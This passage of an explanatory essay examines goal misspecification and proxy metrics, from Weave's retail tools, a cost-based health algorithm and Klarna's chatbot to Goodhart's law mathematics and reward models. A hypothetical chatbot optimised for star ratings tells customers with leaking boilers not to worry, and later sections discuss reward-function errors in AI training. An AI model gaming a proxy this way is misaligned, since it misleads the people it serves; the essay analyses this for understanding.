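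After nearly a year the developers still had several incompatible tools in mind. Under pressure to deliver, they chose the finance team's percentage, mainly because that team had been the most involved. They had doubts from the start, because sales depend partly on how many people are working, so a store that cuts hours to improve its percentage may lose sales as well. They also knew that store managers ignored the existing cap, and the new tool would only help finance adjust the targets behind it. In a trial at 20 stores, revenue and costs did not differ from those of a control group, and scheduling did not visibly change. Weave scrapped the tool in November 2023 and began looking for one to buy.

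Vendraminelli and colleagues attribute the difference to three conditions. First, in the allocation project, one group had undisputed control of the task, and a single line of managers could give the developers access to it. Second, the task was central to the allocators' jobs, so they had a reason to help, whereas for store managers scheduling was a minor task beside dealing with customers, tracking deliveries and arranging displays. The developers chose nine store managers to interview and reached five. Third, allocators all worked in roughly the same way, whereas a store with two people on shift has little in common with one that has a roster of seventy.

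The comparison is unusually good for research of this kind, because the same developers worked on both projects and used the same methods. Inexperience can't explain the failure either, since the success came first. But the researchers picked these two projects because they contrasted, and all three conditions differed between them, so nobody can say which mattered most. The allocation project also had a technical advantage, because Weave could test a sales forecast against years of actual sales. No such record exists for the right number of hours to give a senior salesperson.

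Whether the first project succeeded also depends on whose goal you judge it by. By December 2023 Weave employed about half as many allocators as before, and its executives were delighted. One of the allocators had told the developers, "If you had perfect [sales forecasts], you wouldn't need us anymore… But you don't!" The next employees the developers ask for help may be less willing to share what they know.

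### The argument for better communication

The obvious remedy is to talk more. *AI Apocalypse* quotes RAND's recommendation that organisations ensure technical staff understand a project's purpose and context. As an argument that this would prevent the failure, it needs four premises:

1. The people who commission the work have one definite goal.
2. They can express it fully enough for somebody else to act on.
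3. The builders can turn what they hear into a target variable or an instruction, with the data they have or can get.
4. Once they understand the goal, the builders will pursue it even if something else would be easier to deliver.

If all of these hold, the specification can differ from the goal only because of a misunderstanding, which a conversation should clear up. They hold in the price example. The firm wants profit, the words "total profit" express that well enough, its sales and cost records supply the data, and the data scientist has no reason to prefer revenue. A five-minute conversation raises profit from 1,500 to 1,600. Cases like this must be fairly common, and they shouldn't be neglected just because harder ones exist.

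At CarCorp the premise about data was false. The two teams talked at length, and more talk would not have given them data on the dealers' decisions, though paying dealers to share it might have. At Weave the developers interviewed and shadowed people for months, but grew less sure what to build as they heard more, because there was no single goal to discover. The premise about the builders' motives was also false there. The developers understood that store managers would probably ignore the tool, and built it anyway because they had to deliver something.

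Stanford HAI reports that Karunakaran advises managers to set a deadline for employees to answer developers' emails, and suggests they might create a go-between role for the two groups. Both measures would have saved Weave's developers a lot of waiting, but the developers still wouldn't have known which of the three ideas of a good schedule to adopt. Karunakaran also suggests that Weave could have narrowed the project to the 10 or 20 worst-performing stores. This would have made the work more manageable, but somebody would still have had to define "worst-performing", because a store that looks bad to finance may look fine to its district manager.

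### Goals that nobody can write down in full

Work in economics and law casts doubt on the premise that commissioners can express their goal fully enough. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions people give to AI systems with contracts. A complete contract would state what a worker receives for every possible action in every possible circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long held that people can hardly ever write one. People cannot foresee everything, and it takes too much effort to think through and write down even what they can foresee. Some things that matter cannot be observed, or cannot be proved to a court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later and prefer to renegotiate then. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens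 if the peas are rotten, or if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same reasons apply to a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, and conclude that errors in it are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The price example shows how such an error can occur even when the firm has correctly asked for total profit. Suppose the product is a water pump, and a flood raises demand to 200 − *p*. The most profitable price then rises from 60 to 110. The owner may strongly object to charging flooded neighbours nearly twice the usual price, but never said so because nobody was thinking about floods.

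A human pricing clerk would probably have telephoned the owner first. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with a worker who is paid a fee for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract never mentions vases. Law and custom supply the missing term, and the worker knows that breaking the vase would mean having to pay for the damage, or at least getting a bad reputation. A robot that scores points only for boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. The example applies somewhat less well to language models, which learn many such conventions from human writing. A general assistant would very likely see the problem with the vase, and perhaps with the flood. It is much less likely to know that Weave's senior sales staff expect their 40 hours, because that is not written anywhere the model could have learned it.

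This objection weakens the argument for better communication but does not defeat it. Much of what goes wrong is simple. An organisation can specify "profit, not revenue" in three words, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that some errors are plain misspecification, though these interest them less. A project also does not always need a complete statement of the goal. When the developers at Weave asked an allocator how he decided to override a forecast, he said it was "a feeling you get after doing this for a while". The project succeeded although he could not put his expertise into words. The developers had found a part of the job, predicting sales, that they could check against the records, and the allocators could still override the result.

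If no brief can be complete, an organisation should spend less effort perfecting it at the start and more preparing for gaps. It should decide in advance who will fill them, and keep that person in touch with the builders after launch. The economics of incomplete contracts suggests, as a rough rule, that when a contract cannot settle a decision, authority should go to the party whose unwritten choices most affect the joint result. For the pump firm, that is probably the owner, who answers for both the profits and the neighbours, rather than the data scientist.

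### Vagueness that covers a disagreement

The remaining premise is that there is one definite goal, and people in large organisations may have more reason to leave this premise unexamined than any other. The economist Diane Coyle argues in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that many public policies have no explicit aim because they began as a compromise between people who wanted different things. Coyle considers this healthy in a democracy, but leaving the aim unstated stops working once officials hand the decision to an algorithm, which needs a precise objective.

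One of Coyle's examples is emergency loans to businesses during the pandemic. Ministers can agree on eligibility rules without deciding whether the money should go to the firms with the most employees or to those most likely to repay. But suppose software has to rank two applicants, one with 50 employees and a 60% chance of repaying, the other with 10 employees and a 95% chance. Whoever writes the objective has to decide which firm comes first, and that choice settles, in favour of one side, a disagreement the ministers thought they had avoided.

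In 2020, the UK government used an algorithm to award school grades in place of cancelled exams. It wanted to prevent grade inflation. The algorithm gave most weight to each school's past results, which lowered the grades of the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. It left out small classes, which spared many affluent private schools. After a few days of uproar, the government went back to teachers' predicted grades. Coyle suggests that statisticians might have warned of the consequences if officials had stated their aim publicly beforehand. But stating the aim would not have reconciled it with fairness to individuals, because if a school's grades must match those of earlier years, a pupil who does far better than the school's record has to lose out.

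Vagueness of this kind is often useful to the people who produce it. Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016), quoted in the web post *Political Implementation*, argue that policies need ambiguity so that each part of a coalition can declare victory for its own reasons. Weaver (2012), writing about how governments put policies into practice, accepts that some vagueness may be necessary to get a proposal through Cabinet, but notes that the officials who carry out the policy then lose time arguing about what it means and may bend it towards their own objectives. Zahariadis and Exadaktylos add that when a policy is both ambiguous and bitterly contested, the strength of local coalitions decides the outcome. This fairly describes Weave, where store managers filled in the finance team's spreadsheet and then scheduled as they thought best.

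On this view, asking for a clear objective is a political act and may end the project. That can still waste less work than carrying on. Weave spent more than two years on its scheduling tool, and asking in the first month what a good schedule was would have exposed the disagreement before anyone had written any code. Companies also have an advantage over coalition governments, because they usually employ somebody with the authority to choose. Suppose, in the price example, that the head of sales wants a price of 50, for the revenue and the ten extra customers, and the finance director wants 60, for the extra 100 of profit. They have seen the same table and understand each other perfectly, so another meeting to explain their positions would not help. The chief executive needs to pick a price before the data scientist does it for them.

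## Metrics that measure the wrong thing from the start

An organisation can agree on its goal, explain it well and still choose a metric that does not measure it. At the invented boiler company, more than a third of the calls on the dashboard came from customers who had given up, even before anyone had a bonus to earn. A metric is *invalid* if it tracks the goal too loosely to support the decision based on it, even when relying on it has not changed anyone's behaviour.

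Goodhart's law describes a metric that tracks the goal until pressure to optimise it breaks the relationship. An invalid metric never tracked the goal closely enough to begin with, and better engineering won't fix that, because even a perfect model would be predicting the wrong quantity.

Whether a metric is valid depends on what it is used for. The US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, predicts what people's care will cost next year so that it can pay more to insurers who take on expensive patients. According to *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, the agency used these predictions to adjust payments for at least 65 million Americans in 2024. Cost is the right quantity for that purpose, even though it is hard to predict. A hospital that uses predicted cost to find the patients who most need help is using it as a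 proxy for need, and in the best-documented case it was a bad proxy.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from dedicated nurses and more appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) reports on one of the most widely used.

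Outsiders who study commercial software can usually see only its output. These researchers also had the algorithm's inputs and target variable, and could link its scores to patients' medical records at a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using data from 2013 to 2015.

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the total cost of the patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it asked the primary care doctor to consider the programme.

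If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. At the cut-off for automatic referral, however, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

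When predicting cost, the algorithm treated Black and White patients almost identically. At the median score, Black patients' care cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients' care cost $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less, so an algorithm that predicted spending accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were. All of these patients had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

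To estimate how this affected the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off. They replaced healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is not an estimate of what a corrected algorithm would achieve, because the simulation sorts patients by how ill they actually were, which no algorithm knows in advance.

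In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target variable, and tested them on patients whose data they had not used in training. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
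|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at finding what its target variable describes, but all have some ability to find the others. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group also has about 40% more of the illness, though the model misses some expensive patients. A buyer who looked only at the table's three middle columns would not see the change in the share of Black patients and might think the choice of target was a technicality.

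Doctors had the final say on enrolment but hardly corrected the scores. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each level of score. Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the data do not record, but their review was a weak safeguard against a bad target variable.

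Obermeyer and colleagues then reported their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data on 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the same data and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

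The new target variable is still a proxy. Doctors can only diagnose patients they see, so worse access to care probably lowers a patient's count of chronic conditions as well as their bill, and the true gap may be larger than the measured one. Even a perfect measure of illness would not quite capture the goal, which is presumably to help patients as much as possible with the places available. Health systems assume that the sickest patients will benefit most. This is plausible, but an extra nurse might help a patient with three conditions more than one with six, who might be too ill for the nurse to make much difference.

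### Cost-based tools since 2019

New York's financial and health regulators quickly wrote to UnitedHealth Group, telling it to show that the algorithm, Impact Pro, did not discriminate, or to stop using it (the letter is quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, UnitedHealth described the score as one of many pieces of information and thanked the researchers for their "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". Nobody had disputed that the model predicted cost accurately.

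Milliman, another maker of risk scores, tested two of its own models on a sample of Medicare patients, using the 2019 study's definition of bias, and found no sign of it. As the vendor, Milliman has an interest in that result, but the test is the right one because it compares scores with illness.

It is hard to establish how many health systems still choose patients by predicted cost. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, call it "a common strategy", but they cite the 2019 study for this, so their review is poor evidence that the practice has continued. There are alternatives. The health system OSF HealthCare scores patients on factors such as their number of conditions and recent hospital stays, as *Increasing access to care through digital health for the Medicaid population* describes. Charlson, Wells and Hollenberg (2026), in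 *Charlson comorbidity health analytics*, tested a score built from 38 chronic conditions on 27,190 people with the same employer's insurance. Its stated purpose is to reduce unplanned hospital stays "and resultant high costs", so lowering costs is still an aim, although the score is based on illness.

Much of the wider reform has dealt with the use of race as an input, rather than the choice of target variable. In January 2025, STAT News' *As deadline looms, health systems rush to ensure clinical algorithms don't discriminate* reported that US health systems had phased out several tools that used race as an input. That change would not have affected the cost algorithm, which never used race. Federally funded health systems also had until May 2025 to vet their tools for discrimination, but it was unclear how they would do it. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing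 Racial Bias in Health Care*, describes federal requirements as narrowing and urges hospital leaders to audit tools for fairness before buying them. If the requirements keep narrowing, the detection of badly chosen target variables will depend largely on buyers' voluntary audits.

### Why the better system depends on how many people read its output

The cost algorithm had the wrong target variable. An organisation can also choose the right target and then compare competing systems with a score that does not reflect how it will use them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a RAND report for the US Department of Defense, examines this problem for software that directs analysts' attention. More images and reports arrive each day than anyone can review. The software marks each one as useful or not, and the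 analysts review the ones marked useful first.

*Precision* and *recall* measure how well the software does this. Precision is the share of marked items that are useful, and recall is the share of useful items that the software marks. Marking everything gives perfect recall but very low precision, while marking one item a day, correctly, gives perfect precision but almost no recall.

Accuracy, the share of all items that the software labels correctly, is the measure most people would ask for, and Ish and colleagues show how badly it can mislead. In their example, 10,000 images arrive each day, 10 of them are useful, and an analyst has time for 100. Without software, the analyst finds one useful image every ten days. With a system that is 98% accurate and has 62% recall (the share of useful images it flags), the analyst finds three a day. With one that is 99% accurate but has 10% recall, the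 analyst finds only one a day. Nearly all the images are useless, so accuracy mostly rewards software for rejecting images, and a program that flagged none would be 99.9% accurate.

In that example the less accurate system has both better recall and better precision, so it is the better choice however many images the analyst reads. The choice is harder when one system has better precision and the other has better recall. Suppose that 1,000 reports arrive each day, 100 of them useful, and that each analyst can read 50.

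- The Narrow system marks 50 reports, of which 40 are useful. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.
- The Broad system marks 200 reports, of which 80 are useful. Its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%.

While there are still marked reports left to read, the expected number of useful ones found is the precision times the number read. Once the marked reports run out, analysts have found every useful report that the system marked, and must pick at random from the rest. With Narrow, 60 useful reports remain among 950 unmarked ones, so each further report has only about a 6% chance of being useful. If *N* reports arrive, *U* of them useful, and the system marks *F* of them, then an organisation that reads *M* reports can expect to find:

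- precision × *M*, if *M* is no greater than *F*
- recall × *U* + (*M* − *F*) × (1 − recall) × *U* / (*N* − *F*), if *M* is greater than *F*

| Analysts | Reports read | Useful reports found with Narrow | Useful reports found with Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 43 | 40 |
| 3 | 150 | 46 | 60 |
| 4 | 200 | 49 | 80 |

The ranking reverses at about 109 reports a day, so an agency with two analysts should buy Narrow and one with three should buy Broad. No single score for the software can show this. Narrow is 93% accurate and Broad 86%, regardless of staffing. Engineers often combine precision and recall into one number called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is 0.53 for both systems, even though with one analyst Narrow finds twice as many useful reports as Broad, and with four analysts Broad finds about 60% more than Narrow.

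Narrow and Broad could be the same program with different thresholds. Many systems score each item and mark those above a threshold, which the owner can raise or lower. Ish and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best threshold marks exactly as many items as the analysts can read. If it marks more, the analysts choose at random from the marked items, when a higher threshold would have given them a larger share of relevant ones. If it marks fewer, they spend part of the day without the software's help. So an agency should reset the threshold when it hires or loses staff.

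The model is deliberately simple. Ish and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the fact that some useful reports matter far more than others, that items take different times to read, and that a good analyst can often tell from a glance what to skip. It also suits a daily pile of reports better than an alarm, which has to sound when something happens. Because the systems they compare are invented, the report proves that rankings can reverse but doesn't show how often they do in real purchases.

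Some organisations can avoid the problem by putting a price on errors. An advertiser loses the price of an advert if the person who sees it does not buy, and gains the profit on the sale minus that price if they do. It can therefore rank systems by expected profit, which is very close to what it wants. An air base cannot do the same for missile warnings, because there is no agreed way to weigh a disrupted afternoon against lost lives. The RAND model avoids this difficulty by treating a false alarm as a use of the analysts' limited time, and estimating how many useful items they will find in that time.

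Precision and recall still depend on who decides what counts as "useful". If an agency labels a report useful because analysts rated similar ones highly in the past, a system with excellent recall will find more of what analysts already like. That may not be what they most need to know, in which case the agency would be making the same kind of mistake as predicting cost instead of illness.

### Klarna's customer-service assistant

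Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced a customer-service chatbot with OpenAI at the start of 2024. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports the company's announcement that the chatbot had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of all its chats. Finextra reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders in a letter that the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents, the most famous of these figures. Klarna disclosed at the time that its whole workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as people left, and Siemiatkowski hoped to reach 2,000.

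Conversations handled is a usage metric, and agents' worth of work is an estimate of money saved. Neither measures whether customers got their problems solved. But Klarna also considered quality. Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees* reports a 25% drop in repeat inquiries compared with human agents, which is much closer to an outcome metric. It has the same weakness as the boiler company's metric, though, because a customer who does not write again may have an answer or may have given up. *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, credited the assistant with better results than the earlier human-only system.

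In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He had said in February that AI could already do every job that humans do (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a group of remote workers who could log in when they chose, and hoped that they would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents it still used. Siemiatkowski now thought it critical to promise customers that "there will be always a human if you want" (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*).

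CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* argued at the time that this was an adjustment, though many people took it as a retreat from AI. Later events support that argument. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna would still not replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer-service agents. Sacra reports that by early 2026 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, while people served its most valued customers. In November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for another assistant, which shops and makes bookings for customers through WhatsApp and iMessage (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

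The agent count has not become a better measure since. *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (Miller, 2026) reports that the AI handles about 1.3 million inquiries a month and does the work of around 800 agents. That implies about 1,600 conversations per agent replaced, compared with some 3,300 in the first-month figures. Harder questions might explain the difference, or the two sets of figures may measure different things. Either way, the agent count cannot be compared from year to year without knowing how Klarna calculates it.

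The frequent use of Klarna as proof that companies automate for cost and regret it rests on one executive's candid remark. The executive identified the error exactly, since a saving in wages doesn't measure how well customers were answered, but Klarna did not publish a measure of quality that fell. wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $1.01 billion, a smaller loss and profits below expectations, but these results don't show whether service got worse because they depend far more on lending and shopping than on chat.

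### Whether a check before launch would catch the error

A natural safeguard in all these cases would have been to test the metric before launch. Such a test works only if the organisation can observe the goal, or something much closer to it than the metric, for at least a sample of cases, and then makes the right comparison.

The health algorithm is the best argument for testing early. The evidence was in ordinary medical records, and a news report in the AI Incident Database says that the researchers came across the problem while running routine statistical checks. The manufacturer could reproduce the result on its own data once somebody told it what to look for. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a method for spotting the biased target variable from only 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available, so the amount of data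 needed does not seem to be much of an obstacle. However, its developers tried the method on the 2019 case, where they already knew about the bias, and it might do less well on one that nobody has yet described.

The industry tested these tools but did not make the right comparison. An actuaries' evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, judged them by how accurately they predicted cost, and such a test cannot reveal that cost is the wrong thing to predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the right question, which is whether the prediction target is "an appropriate proxy" for patients' outcomes or needs. But a hospital manager in 2018 could have answered yes in good faith, because sicker patients do cost more on average.

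*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost measure would have passed a conventional validity check. This is true of a check against cost, and probably of one that looked only at the overall correlation between cost and illness. But the claim is too broad, because Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with a standard calibration test, which compares how ill people in different groups are at the same score.

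Sometimes an organisation can observe its goal, but only with a lot of work or money. In RAND's example with 10 useful images among 10,000, a test set with 50 useful images needs about 50,000 hand-labelled images. At 100 images a day, the analyst would need 500 working days to label them, and the estimate of recall could still be off by about 13 percentage points either way. A better measure is often still worth it. Coots and colleagues trained example models of diabetes risk on data from a national health survey that included blood tests. Relying only on doctors' past diagnoses would have risked underestimating the disease in groups who see doctors less.

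Other goals cannot be measured until the system is running. Whether a care programme helps a patient depends on what would have happened without it, and no medical record contains that. A health system could find out by offering places at random to some patients near the cut-off and following both groups, but only after starting the programme. Before launch, Klarna could have caught wrong answers by having people rate the chatbot's replies to old questions. Those ratings would not have shown whether customers would trust the company less a year later because they struggled to reach a person. A trial on a small random share of customers would have given some idea, but Klarna would have had to wait for the results.

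Test results from before launch also go out of date. In January 2019, the US Veterans Health Administration began using a risk score that it had trained on records from 2016, and *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examines how the score's performance changed in use. The change that makes a result outdated may be unrelated to the software. If an agency tests Narrow and Broad with two analysts in mind, buys Narrow and then hires a third analyst, it has the wrong system even though its test was correct at the time. Ish and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the checks at intervals, including whether people still use the system as planned.

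Even a good test on past data covers only a period when nobody had a reason to raise the number. The count of chronic conditions was a better guide to need than cost was, but doctors had kept those records for other purposes. If clinics learned that extra diagnoses won their patients places on the programme, they might record more of them, and the count could become a less accurate guide to need.

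## How optimising a proxy separates it from the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a metric can separate it from the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The boiler company could run into all four. Suppose it stops counting calls and instead asks customers to rate each chat from one to five stars. At first the ratings are a fair guide, because chats that get the boiler working average 4.2 stars and the rest average 2.9. The company then tries to raise the average.

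The company's engineers write 50 versions of the chatbot, try each on 100 customers, and keep the version with the highest rating, 4.6 stars. That version is probably better than most, but its rating was probably also raised by luck, such as a run of customers reporting simple faults. When the company gives it to everybody, the rating drops to 4.3. This drop is an example of the regressional effect, which occurs because picking the highest score selects for error in the score as well as for the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable, because any inexact metric has some error to select for.

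Among the 50 chatbot versions, the friendlier ones got better ratings and also got more boilers working, because customers who felt at ease answered more of the diagnostic questions. The company then trains the chatbot to maximise the rating, and the resulting chatbot tells people with a leaking boiler not to worry. None of the original versions did this, so the original data could not show how it would affect the number of boilers working. This is the extremal effect, in which a very high score takes the company outside the range where it had observed the relationship between ratings and working boilers. The relationship may have been curved but looked straight over a short range. Or conditions may change at some boundary, as with a wind gauge that gives false readings above the speed it was built for.

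The marketing department, meanwhile, notices that high ratings go with working boilers, and gives a £5 voucher to everyone who fills in the survey. Ratings rise, but no more boilers work than before, because a working boiler causes a good rating and not the other way round. This is the causal effect, which arises only when somebody acts on the metric or on something connected to it. A company that only chose among existing versions by their ratings would avoid it, but would still face the regressional and extremal effects.

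Finally, the company hands the chatbot to an outside firm and pays for every five-star rating. The firm sends the survey only to customers who have typed "thank you". This effect is adversarial because the firm has its own goal and uses its knowledge of the metric to achieve that goal. Manheim and Garrabrant class Campbell's law as an adversarial effect, and note that an adversary usually works through the other effects. Choosing who gets the survey, for example, changes the metric but has no effect on the boilers.

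These causes of inflated ratings need different remedies. Testing each version on 1,000 customers instead of 100 would remove much of the luck, but the vouchers and the selective survey would inflate the ratings however many customers were sampled.

### What a high score predicts

The regressional effect has a simple formula. Give each version of the chatbot a true value *G*, meaning how well it serves the goal, and a score *M* = *G* + *E*, where *E* is the error. Measure both from their averages, so that a typical version has a true value of 0 and an error of 0. If *G* and *E* are independent and follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), then among versions that score *m*:

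expected *G* = *m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*E*))

Here "var" is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity spreads. If the true value *G* and the error *E* have equal variances, the fraction is one half, and a score of 3 predicts a true value of 1.5. The two are then mathematically interchangeable, so on average each accounts for half of the score. If the variance of *E* is a quarter of the variance of *G*, the fraction is 0.8 and a score of 3 predicts a true value of 2.4.

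The table applies the formula to a company that compares more and more versions and keeps the one with the highest score. Both variances are 1, and the figures are averages.

| Versions compared | Score of the winner | True value of the winner | True value if one version in 1,000 has a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

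In the columns before the last, the gap between the winner's score and its true value grows from 1.09 to 2.72, but the true value also rises at every step. Harder selection therefore never does harm under these assumptions. The company should still choose the winner, even though its true value will usually fall short of its score.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes this as the easiest of the four effects to overcome, because Bayesian statistics provides a correction, which is to multiply the score by the fraction. This gives a forecast that is accurate on average, and it can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. If version A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and version B scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 because more customers tried it, their expected true values are 1.5 and 2.0, so the company should pick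 B.

### When harder selection does harm

In the last column of the table, one version in 1,000 has a bug that records every unanswered survey as top marks, so it scores 100 regardless of its quality. A company that compares ten versions has only a 1% chance of including a faulty one, and it would do better to compare 100. A company that compares 10,000 will almost certainly include a faulty version and choose it. The true value of that version is 0 on average, the same as one picked at random.

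Much therefore depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out the consequences for several kinds of tail in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In a simplified case, good versions have a true value of 1 and poor versions 0, and the company keeps every version that scores above some pass mark. To pass a mark of 5, a good version needs an error of at least 4, while a poor one needs an error of at least 5. The table shows how many times more likely a good version is to pass than a poor one.

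| Pass mark | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | about 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

(The normal errors have a variance of 1 and the exponential errors an average of 1. The chance that a power-law error exceeds *x* is 1 divided by *x* to the power 2.5.)

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that raising the mark increasingly favours good versions. With exponential errors, each extra point of error is rarer by the same factor, so raising the mark eventually stops increasing good versions' advantage over poor ones. Power-law errors have a heavy tail, so an error of 10 is not much rarer than an error of 9. Raising the mark then lets relatively more poor versions through, and at a very high mark good and poor versions pass about equally often.

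El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved similar results for goals that vary continuously. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, selecting harder beyond a certain point neither raises nor lowers the goal's value, which they call a weak Goodhart effect. When the errors follow a power law, the goal's value first rises with selection and then falls back to what it would have been without any. Among the top scorers, a higher score then goes with a lower true value, which they call a strong Goodhart effect. But if the goal and the errors both follow power laws, and outstanding versions are more common than enormous errors, selecting harder makes the metric a better guide to the goal.

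A high correlation between metric and goal gives less protection than one might expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, can be counterproductive. This share is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors were normal, a correlation of 0.99 would let the company pick about one candidate in 50 billion before the metric lost much of its meaning. The rule for heavy tails is only rough. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm begins at about one candidate in four million, although the rule's threshold is one in 256.

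These results assume that the error has nothing to do with the goal. That is often false: the over-reassuring chatbot earns its undeserved stars by leaving leaks alone. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For normal distributions the fraction in the formula becomes

(var(*G*) + *c*) / (var(*G*) + var(*E*) + 2*c*)

where *c* is the covariance, which is positive if errors tend to be high when the goal is high and negative if they tend to be low. As long as the goal varies more than the error does, this fraction is positive, so the goal keeps rising with the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a benign Goodhart effect, because the correlation among the top scorers fades to nothing while the goal goes on improving.

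They also construct a case in which large errors occur with low true values. Harder selection then pushes the goal towards its lowest possible value, and does so faster when the error has a thinner tail, the opposite of what the case where error and goal are independent would suggest. They use "strong" only for falls of this kind, so the earlier power-law example, in which the goal only returns to its average, counts as "weak". El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that if the goal has no lowest value and the worst outcomes have the heaviest tails, optimising the metric can make the expected goal worse without limit.

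An organisation usually cannot tell which case it is in, because the tail consists of rare events and the goal is hard to observe, which is why the organisation uses a proxy. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can predict the point at which optimisation turns harmful, and that for general-purpose AI the harmful case is plausibly the default. They add that limited data and computing power prevent a trained model from exactly satisfying even the objective its developers wrote down. The claim about the turning point seems right for anyone who has only the metric, although an organisation that can occasionally measure the goal may notice when optimisation becomes harmful. The claim about the default goes beyond the mathematics, because nobody has established how common heavy-tailed errors are among real metrics. Majka and El-Mhamdi list this among the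 questions still to study.

### The same curve in language-model training

Developers of language models face the same proxy problem. They want answers that people would judge to be good, but people cannot judge each of the millions of answers a model produces in training. So developers collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model until the reward model scores its answers highly.

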